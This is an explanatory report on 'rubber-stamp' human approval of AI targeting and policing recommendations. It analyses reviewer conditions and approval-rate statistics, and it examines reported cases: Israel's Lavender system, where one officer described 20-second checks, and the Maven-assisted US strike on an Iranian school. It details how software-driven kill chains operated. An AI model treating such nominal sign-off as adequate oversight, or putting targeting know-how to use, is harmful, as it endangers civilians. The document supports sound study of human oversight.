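# Rubber-stamp human approval of AI recommendations in military targeting and policing

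## When is human approval of a machine's recommendation only nominal?

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes options for a person who formally decides. Armies use these systems to pick out buildings and people as possible targets. Police forces use them to match a face from a shop's camera against a database of photographs, to rank places by expected crime, and to score individuals for risk. The organisations that run them generally stress that the software only recommends and a human decides. Critics say that in some reported cases the human merely confirmed what was on the screen, and they call this a rubber stamp.

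This disagreement matters because some rules apply only where a machine decides alone. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and seizures, although its revised AI directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive the ban, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. If one click by an officer counts as human judgment, such a ban forbids almost nothing. British lawmakers have tried to close this gap by amending the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, so that a police decision about a person counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "meaningful".

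### From data to action

Cameras, drones, informants and databases supply video, phone records, arrest photographs and crime reports. The software compares this material with patterns that its developers specified or that it extracted from past examples, and produces a recommendation, which may be a target, a name, a face match, a place, a risk score or an alert. A person then approves or overrides the recommendation. If the person approves it, a crew may release a bomb or officers may knock on a door.

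Approval, or sign-off, is the recorded human act required before anyone may carry out a recommendation. One recommendation can receive several approvals. In a face search, the software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. An analyst picks one, a detective adopts the analyst's choice, and a judge may sign a warrant. The later approvals add something only if the people giving them look at something new.

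People also make choices long before a recommendation appears, such as which data to collect and how high a score must be before it reaches a screen. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, cites James Baker's argument that a human is always involved because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy it. The UK data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the opposite view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says that designing a system does not count as involvement in a decision, because design happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The regulator is right for the present question, because good design reduces the number of wrong recommendations but does not show an officer whether the one on the screen is wrong.

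### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually describe the approver's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. A fully autonomous weapon, with the human out of the loop, selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with "operator-supervised".

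These labels describe how people use a machine as much as what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

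The labels also depend on which stage of an attack they describe. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and fires. The missile then finds the aircraft with its own radar and computes the interception. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

American policy does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, lists that supposed requirement among the myths he sets out to dispel in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The governing directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase without a formal definition. The directive also covers weapon systems, while decision-support software is used earlier, when staff are still compiling the list of targets. If a crewed aircraft bombs a building from a software-generated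 list, there is a human in the loop under every definition above, even if nobody examined the list.

DiNapoli objects that the idea of a human "in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of the human's part. A person counts as in the loop, he writes, whether awake or asleep at the switch. He borrows an example from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, in which an operator with no other information presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on. He compares this with a real system, the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but has only a short time before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. One former operator said that the human "just presses the button that gives the authorization", and some writers conclude that such an operator is really out of the loop.

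### The counterfactual test

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that the person would refuse a wrong recommendation, such as one that mistakes a clinic for a military target or a stranger for a suspect. If the person would have approved the recommendation whether or not it was right, the approval was nominal, and a timer that released the recommendation after the same delay would have had the same effect.

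Reviewers usually catch some errors, so their approval can be a real check on one kind of error and only nominal for another. For example, an analyst who compares only a candidate's age and sex with those of the man in the footage will reject an absurd match but approve a lookalike. Face-recognition software ranks faces by similarity, so it is bound to produce lookalikes. A test of whether approval is nominal should therefore focus on the errors that the software tends to make.

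Nominal approval can be reasonable. The operator of a C-RAM gun who authorises every shot at an incoming rocket may be acting sensibly, since hesitating is so dangerous. In that case a commander made the judgment earlier, when deciding to switch the gun on in that place. Nominal approval becomes a problem when an institution cites the operator's button press as evidence that somebody weighed the individual shot.

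The test concerns something that did not happen, so an investigator cannot settle it directly from a log. The investigator has to ask instead whether the approver was in a position to refuse a wrong recommendation.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

For approval to be more than nominal, the approver most needs information beyond the machine's output, time to use it, the competence to interpret it, the authority to reject the recommendation, and freedom from penalty for doing so.

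Information comes first because the others are useless without it. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score can refuse a recommendation, but only by guessing. It helps to have corroboration, meaning evidence that supports the recommendation and does not derive from it. Regulators do not always insist on this. One ICO example of meaningful involvement is a manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing the records of the automated clocking-in system that flagged the employee. The manager may well have exercised discretion over the warning, but if the clock had recorded the arrivals wrongly, its own records might not have revealed the error. On the counterfactual test, the approval would then be nominal for that kind of error.

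The time a reviewer needs depends on how much there is to check, so no number of seconds suits every case. In the best-known example of short checks, unnamed Israeli officers described spending about twenty seconds per target in Gaza, though the Israeli military disputes their accounts. DiNapoli cites Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, who argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable human has enough time to deliberate. Under the ICO's draft, a competent reviewer should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

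A reviewer's authority to reject a recommendation can exist only on paper. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where colleagues routinely ignore the overseer's objections. Penalties can make the authority just as meaningless. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must have the authority to override the system and be confident that nobody will punish them for using it (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). An officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but no approvals, has that authority but is penalised for using it.

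Under the ICO's draft, a human must also review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person, while it can still be changed. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The regulator wrote this for employers, banks and public offices, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to armies, since reviewing a strike afterwards may improve the next one but cannot help the people already hit.

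Meeting all five conditions makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Sterz and colleagues propose a stricter list, on which oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two go beyond the five conditions. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which a dull job can weaken in anyone, and fitting intentions means that the person wants to prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four requirements and suggests that more motivating work might make the right intentions likelier. These proposals are conceptual, and they use words such as "sufficient" without setting thresholds. They do explain how a trained officer with time and full authority may still approve an error, a possibility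 tested in experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice against other available evidence).

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Journalists and auditors cannot conclude that a review was empty just because the reviewers approved nearly everything.

Let e be the machine's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Wrong recommendations that get through make up e(1 − d) of the total. Correct ones that get through make up (1 − e)(1 − r). The approval rate is the sum of the two, and the share of wrong items among those approved is:

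e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

In an invented example, two units each handle 1,000 recommendations and approve 98% of them. In the careful unit, the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches every error. In the careless unit, the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer rejects 2% of recommendations at random.

| Invented example | Careful unit | Careless unit |
|---|---|---|
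| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 20 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations refused | 0 | 18 |
| Approved in total | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong among the approved | 0 | 98 |
| Share of approved items that are wrong | 0% | 10% |

An outsider who sees only the approval rate cannot tell these units apart. In the careless unit, 10% of the recommendations were wrong before review, and 10% of the approved ones are wrong after it. Whenever d equals r, the formula reduces to e, whatever the approval rate. A reviewer who refused half of all recommendations by tossing a coin would look strict, but 10% of the approved items would still be wrong. Review lowers the share of errors only if the reviewer refuses wrong items more often than correct ones.

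The approval rate becomes informative once someone has independently measured the error rate. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers refused only 20, then even if all 20 refusals were correct, the reviewers approved 80 wrong recommendations, about 8.2% of the 980 approved. This minimum depends on what counts as wrong. Software may identify a fighter correctly, but attacking him at home could still be unlawful because of who else is in the house. An error rate that covers only mistaken identity leaves out such cases.

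Measuring d itself requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way is to mix seeded errors, recommendations known to be wrong, in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Asking reviewers whether they check is a poor substitute. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are businesses' own reports of their effort and don't show how many errors the checking caught. The ICO's 2019 advice was more useful. It asked organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

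### Mistaken approvals and ignored recommendations

A considered approval can turn out wrong. Suppose an analyst checks a proposed target against fresh imagery and a separate source, finds both consistent with an empty warehouse, and approves it, but a family had moved in that morning. The counterfactual test concerns the range of errors the check could have caught, and this check would have caught many, so missing one does not make the approval nominal. Even a reviewer who catches nine in ten wrong recommendations will approve one in ten. Whether the analyst was negligent or the evidence misled everyone is a separate question.

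Most nominal approvals do no visible harm, because most recommendations are right if the software is good. A unit may therefore have a clean record even though its reviewers have contributed nothing. Nobody will find out until the software's error rate rises, for example because the enemy changes its habits or a police force loads poorer photographs.

If officers receive a map of predicted crime but patrol where they would have gone anyway, the software has had no influence and there is no approval to assess. The likely problem is distrust or indifference, which telling officers to be more sceptical would make worse. Records can obscure whether officers ignored a recommendation or made a decision about it. A database may record a click that only acknowledges an alert as agreement, and an alert that expired unread as a refusal. If expired alerts are counted as refusals, officers will seem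 to disagree with the software far more often than they did.

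## What is reported about human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza?

The best-known claim that soldiers merely confirmed a machine's recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after militants led by Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. Six months later, in *Lavender*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported what six Israeli intelligence officers told him about the software that proposed targets. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of such systems. Abraham identifies them by single letters or not at all.

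He wrote for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli sister publications. The Guardian also published the accounts, but Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so claims that appear in both come from the same six people. The Israeli military denies their most serious claims.

### What the three systems did

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that drew partly on press reports, says the system's lists covered tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets were civilian structures that, according to intelligence analysts, the army hit to shock people into pressuring Hamas. Officers told +972 Magazine, for its investigation *A mass assassination factory*, that the Gospel let the army strike homes on a massive scale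 even where the only Hamas member was junior.

The Israeli military at first advertised the Gospel, its AI targeting system. In December 2023 it said that AI was selecting many of its targets in real time and that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by then.

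Lavender recommends people as targets. The officers said it analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100. The score rates how likely the person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks people, mainly through their phones, after officers have marked them. It alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details.

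The officers who described rubber-stamping were talking about names generated by Lavender, mainly those of low-ranking suspects. They said much less about how analysts reviewed buildings recommended by the Gospel, so the twenty-second check reported for Lavender can't be assumed to apply to the Gospel.

### How Lavender produced a score

Human Rights Watch describes the probable method, based on a February 2023 presentation by the officer who headed AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. In this method, called positive unlabelled learning, developers give an algorithm data about people the military already believes to be militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm looks for features that the suspected militants share, then rates the rest of the population by how closely they resemble them.

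The training data don't identify which of the unlabelled people are certainly civilians. A high score therefore means that someone's data resemble a militant's, which can have innocent explanations. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the developers made this worse by using the term "Hamas operative" loosely and including employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data.

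A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, published under a pseudonym, gives examples of features that could raise a person's score in a system of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not have used these features. If it did, the war itself would have raised scores, because people who flee their homes change address and, as one officer remarked, Palestinians in wartime change phones all the time.

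### One name from score to strike

B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that most of its mistakes occurred when a Hamas operative had given his phone to a civilian, such as his son, his older brother or another man.

The brother now carries a device with an incriminating history. Lavender gives him a high score, and if the score exceeds that day's threshold, he joins the list of potential targets. In earlier wars, an officer would then have begun a long process called "incrimination", which meant cross-checking evidence of the person's role, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, an Arab News article relaying the Guardian's account, says several people would have discussed the target and a legal adviser would have signed off. The six officers said that for junior suspects in this war, the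 army stopped requiring anyone to ask why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

The only remaining check was whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so officers treated a woman's name as a machine error. B. said that he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

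The brother passes the check because he has a male voice. By the counterfactual test, B.'s approval was nominal for every man Lavender had wrongly marked.

An officer then enters the brother's name into "Where's Daddy?". The resulting alert shows at best that his phone is at home. Human Rights Watch argues that neither cell-tower data nor phone GPS is accurate enough to place a particular person in a particular building for an attack.

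Someone must then consider who else is in the house. The officers said that software took the number of people registered there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbours had gone, a house with ten registered residents was counted as having five. To save time, the army did not watch the house to check the estimate, and one source recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding in it. If the estimate was within the permitted number of civilian deaths, the strike could go ahead.

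A strike may come hours after the alert. One officer told +972 Magazine about an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m., by which time the target had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. The officers said that for junior suspects the army had also stopped doing its usual assessment after a strike, so nobody checked whether the target had died or how many others had.

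In this account, every check after the one for a male voice concerns the house. Nobody reconsiders whether the brother is a militant, and without an assessment after the strike, nobody learns that he was not. The army therefore could not use the strikes to check whether its estimate of Lavender's accuracy still held.

### What the 10% and the 20 seconds measure

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior suspects. The error rate comes from a test about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and found 90% of them correct. The army then authorised officers to adopt the lists.

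A name counted as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas. B. took the result to mean that a tenth of the people marked did not belong to the military wing, but affiliation is a different standard from membership in that wing. A civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated without being a fighter. The officers do not explain how the staff classified such people. If the staff counted them as correct, more than 10% of the names belonged to people outside the armed wings.

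Taken at face value, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people means that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The number who died because of these errors could be lower, since being on the list did not mean that the army had attacked someone. C., another of the officers, spoke of moving on from one abandoned strike with "another 36,000 waiting". The number could also be higher, since a strike on a wrongly marked man could kill his whole family.

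Even as a count of wrong names, the figure is imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold also changed. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. If higher scores do indicate a higher chance of being a militant, the names added by lowering the threshold are less likely to be militants than those already on the list, so a 10% error rate measured at one threshold would be too low for a lower one.

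A system can be wrong about 10% of the people on its list and still seldom err about any given civilian. Gaza had well over two million residents who were not fighters, and 3,700 wrong marks among them is fewer than two in every thousand. When a tool scores a whole population to find a small group, even such rare mistakes add up to a substantial part of the list.

Checking that a target was male could remove very few of these errors. If one in ten of the wrong names had been a woman's and the officers had caught them all, the error rate would have fallen from 10% to about 9.1%.

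At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At that pace, 60 names a day would take 20 minutes. A hundred analysts spending five minutes on each name could have checked the whole list in about four working days. These figures suggest that the number of names alone did not force the checks to be so short, although the 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of his own work and may not describe other officers.

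A five-minute check might not have revealed that a phone was borrowed, and properly incriminating a target took much longer. The officers said the effort was not worth it. One who defended the practice said that officers should spend their time verifying senior commanders, and that for a junior militant the army was willing to accept the margin of error and "live with it". B. agreed that the system had proven itself, and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

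This argument is partly defensible. If tired and grieving officers would have made more errors than the software, more checking by them could have made the list worse. But Abraham's article does not compare the two error rates, and the officers did not say that the army had done so. The argument also concerns whether to trust the list as a whole, so it gives B.'s signature on each name no separate purpose.

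### What commanders set

Software supplied the scores, the alerts and the estimates of how many people were in a house. The officers attribute the rest of the process to human decisions, starting with who counted as a target. In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed operatives in their private homes only if they were senior commanders. After 7 October it decided to extend this practice to every operative of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The new policy required names that only software could supply quickly.

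Commanders also chose the score threshold for targets. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more. When the army lowered the threshold, Lavender's results began to include police officers and civil defence staff. Lower-ranking officers made some of these choices. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

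Two officers said the army also set a limit in the first weeks on how many civilians a strike on a junior suspect could kill. One put the limit at 20 and the other at 15. Previously, the army had authorised no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. B. remembered the limit being 15 in the first week, when nobody counted properly, then falling to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and then rising again. A., who served in a target operation room, said the limit was 20 for most of his service.

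For comparison, +972 Magazine cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State. He said in 2021 that his forces typically accepted no civilian deaths when targeting a low-level commander, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

A fixed limit could apply to thousands of strikes without anyone weighing the military value of a particular man against the harm to people around him, as the laws of war require. Whether a strike fell within the limit also depended on an estimate of how many people were at home. A building registered to 30 people in a half-evacuated neighbourhood would be counted as holding 15 and fall within B.'s first limit, even if all 30 had stayed.

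The officers describe closer review of strikes on senior commanders. Staff verified the target and followed up after the strike, and on several occasions the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one man. B. recalled a strike on 2 December 2023 against the commander of a Hamas battalion in Shuja'iya, a district of Gaza City. "We knew that we would kill over 100 civilians," he said, and he felt that this crossed a red line. The approval was not nominal, because people understood what they were authorising, but their closer attention did not make the limits any stricter. By these accounts, commanders had also set the most lethal terms of Lavender's use themselves, though whether they could use the system to avoid responsibility for the junior strikes is a separate question.

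### The military's reply

The Israeli military immediately denied the reports. Shoshani, a military spokesman, said on social media that what the Guardian had described was "a mere database", similar to those in other armies, according to UPI (2024). In a longer statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that the database cross-references intelligence sources to produce current information on members of armed groups. It said that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that the IDF used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

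The IDF (2024) described its procedures in more detail in an article published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026. According to the article, a trained analyst must always identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Specialists from other fields then give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules do not let any technology determine targets in place of a human, and being listed in Lavender is not enough to treat someone as a target. The military says that the tools make analysis more accurate and calls the claim that they select targets autonomously completely false.

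The military says its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbid strikes on whole categories of people without such an assessment. It says it uses a variety of methods to assess harm, and judges proportionality by what commanders knew beforehand, not by the results. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

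### How far the accounts can be reconciled

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law site Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and finds them at least partly consistent. It likens the tools to a specialised search engine and distinguishes gathering data from analysing it. The crucial question is whether anyone analyses and vets the machine's suggestions before they go to the team that handles the strike.

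Both sides agree that a person approved each target and that a later stage considered the strike. B. said that his approval was subject to a collateral damage review. The two sides disagree about what the analyst had to find out. The later review could catch a misidentified person only if it checked identity again, and according to the officers it dealt with the building and the people in it.

The military's and the officers' accounts could be reconciled if the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. The June 2024 article largely concerns what procedures require and which regulations are in force. The officers said the army had stopped generating junior targets en masse by April 2024, so an accurate description of the rules in June would not show what analysts did the previous October. But this explains only part of the conflict. The military also told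 +972 that "each target is examined individually", and the officers described a policy of adopting the list, not the laziness of a few colleagues.

The phrase "sole basis", which recurs in the military's account, is also less strict than it sounds, because an officer who confirms a male voice has technically relied on something besides the software. The military describes a more demanding process for suggestions from the Gospel, which would rule out such a limited check. Under that process, an analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion in light of the sources behind it and consult additional sources "to the extent" that they are relevant, but corroboration is not required.

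The military's flat denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is the hardest part of its account to reconcile with the public record. In a 2023 presentation, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that had picked out commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, as the military does now, but he spoke before the war, so his talk is not evidence of how carefully people made those decisions during it.

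There is much stronger outside confirmation that the tools exist than of how people used them. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. In May 2024 it found files that the military had apparently put online by mistake, with figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. It thought the files came from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm but could not confirm this. If they did, the estimates of who was in a building started from old numbers. *Kill Lists*, a later article in the London Review of Books, reports that its author's own sources confirmed the wide use of all three tools over two years of war. This supports the claim that the systems mattered but does not corroborate the 20-second figure.

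The strength of the claims in Abraham's article varies a good deal.

| Claim | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked | Four |
| About 20 seconds per name | One, about his own work |
| Fixed civilian-death limits for junior suspects | Two, who gave different numbers |
| Only unguided bombs for junior suspects | Three |
| A strike on a home when the target was absent | Three, about an incident they witnessed |

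The officers also disagree about dates. They said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the lists expanded to tens of thousands of names a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. E., another officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If E. is right, the period of automatic approval was much shorter than the other accounts imply, or hardly overlapped with the heaviest bombing. The officers may have seen different parts of the operation, but the article does not resolve the disagreement.

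There is still some reason to believe the sources on the main point. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says that some of them are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. Those who defended the reliance on Lavender had no obvious motive to invent a careless procedure. But the sources' testimony is anonymous, and all of it reached the public through one journalist.

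The White House said in April 2024 that it was looking into Israel's use of the tool. Records would settle the matter if they showed how long analysts kept each name open, what they consulted, how many names they rejected and why, and how the army classified the people in its sample. The military's article includes none of this information.

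## What did human approval check in the 2026 US strikes on Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Officers in the Gaza accounts said they barely looked at the names a machine gave them, but a series of specialists reportedly approved the Minab target and were confident in it. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most public knowledge of the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

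### How the Maven Smart System works

The US military planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The platform grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

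Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in the images, and analysts are responsible for reviewing these labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could hit it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

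Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If he is right, Maven could give reviewers far more time to think, provided commanders use some of the saved time for checking, not just for hitting more targets.

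Maven also includes a large language model, which during the Iran war was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company after it refused to drop such limits. Because the ban covers only fully autonomous weapons, it does not apply to a target list that people approve.

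According to a Washington Post article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance as the military planned its attack on Iran. A target could therefore arrive with several recommendations attached (what the object was, whether to strike it, how soon, and with what), all covered by one signature at the end.

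American procedure requires a commander's signature whether software or an analyst proposed the target. A former senior defence official told the Post that someone nominates the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it.

### What the accuracy and speed figures measure

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to these figures, which Livingstone (2026) repeats in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. At these rates, an analyst who accepted every label would get about 40 objects in 100 wrong, compared with 16 when working unaided. The data predate the war by more than a year,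 and the models may have improved since.

The figures concern objects in images, such as a truck or a launcher, not whether those objects are lawful targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, gives an example from Syria in 2019. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

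The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside, and the account does not describe what else the commander knew. Even if Maven identified every vehicle correctly, the commander would still have needed to determine who was inside.

The speed figures have a similar limit. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but its evidence covers staff and time and includes no count of wrong targets before and after Maven.

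### One strike every 86 seconds

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That interval isn't comparable to the 20 seconds per name that one Israeli officer said he spent on a check, because many crews fire at once at targets that other people approved earlier.

Planners had worked on many of these targets long before the attack. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the attack. Centcom's total reached 5,500 targets by 11 March and, according to O'Connor, 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.

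None of this shows how long anyone looked at a target. The Pentagon has not published how many analysts reviewed the targets or how long they worked, so the staffing figures here are invented. If 20 analysts had each worked five 12-hour days on 1,000 targets, each target would have received 72 minutes of an analyst's time, even though the strikes landed 86 seconds apart. If four analysts had done the work in two 12-hour days, each target would have received less than six minutes.

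Officials involved in the inquiry said that in past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, carrying Bloomberg's reporting, September 2026). Those minutes don't measure how long staff spent reviewing targets, because matching a target to an objective is different from checking what the target is. The New Indian Express, summarising the same reporting, says that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

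Preparing targets early gives reviewers more time, but the information can go out of date. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets might not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country launches the operation by choice. The United States chose when to strike, so it could in principle have waited or struck fewer targets.

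### How a school stayed on the list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. The Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Bloomberg found that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

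The classification did not change. The military keeps a database of potential targets, in which each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late.

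In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes at the site and logged remarks about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody updated the entry.

According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June 2026 that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that already shows the painted walls and the pitch. The officials' imagery may have been older than the newspaper's sources believed. Or it may have shown the changes and nobody recognised what they meant, which would be a failure of review as well as of record-keeping.

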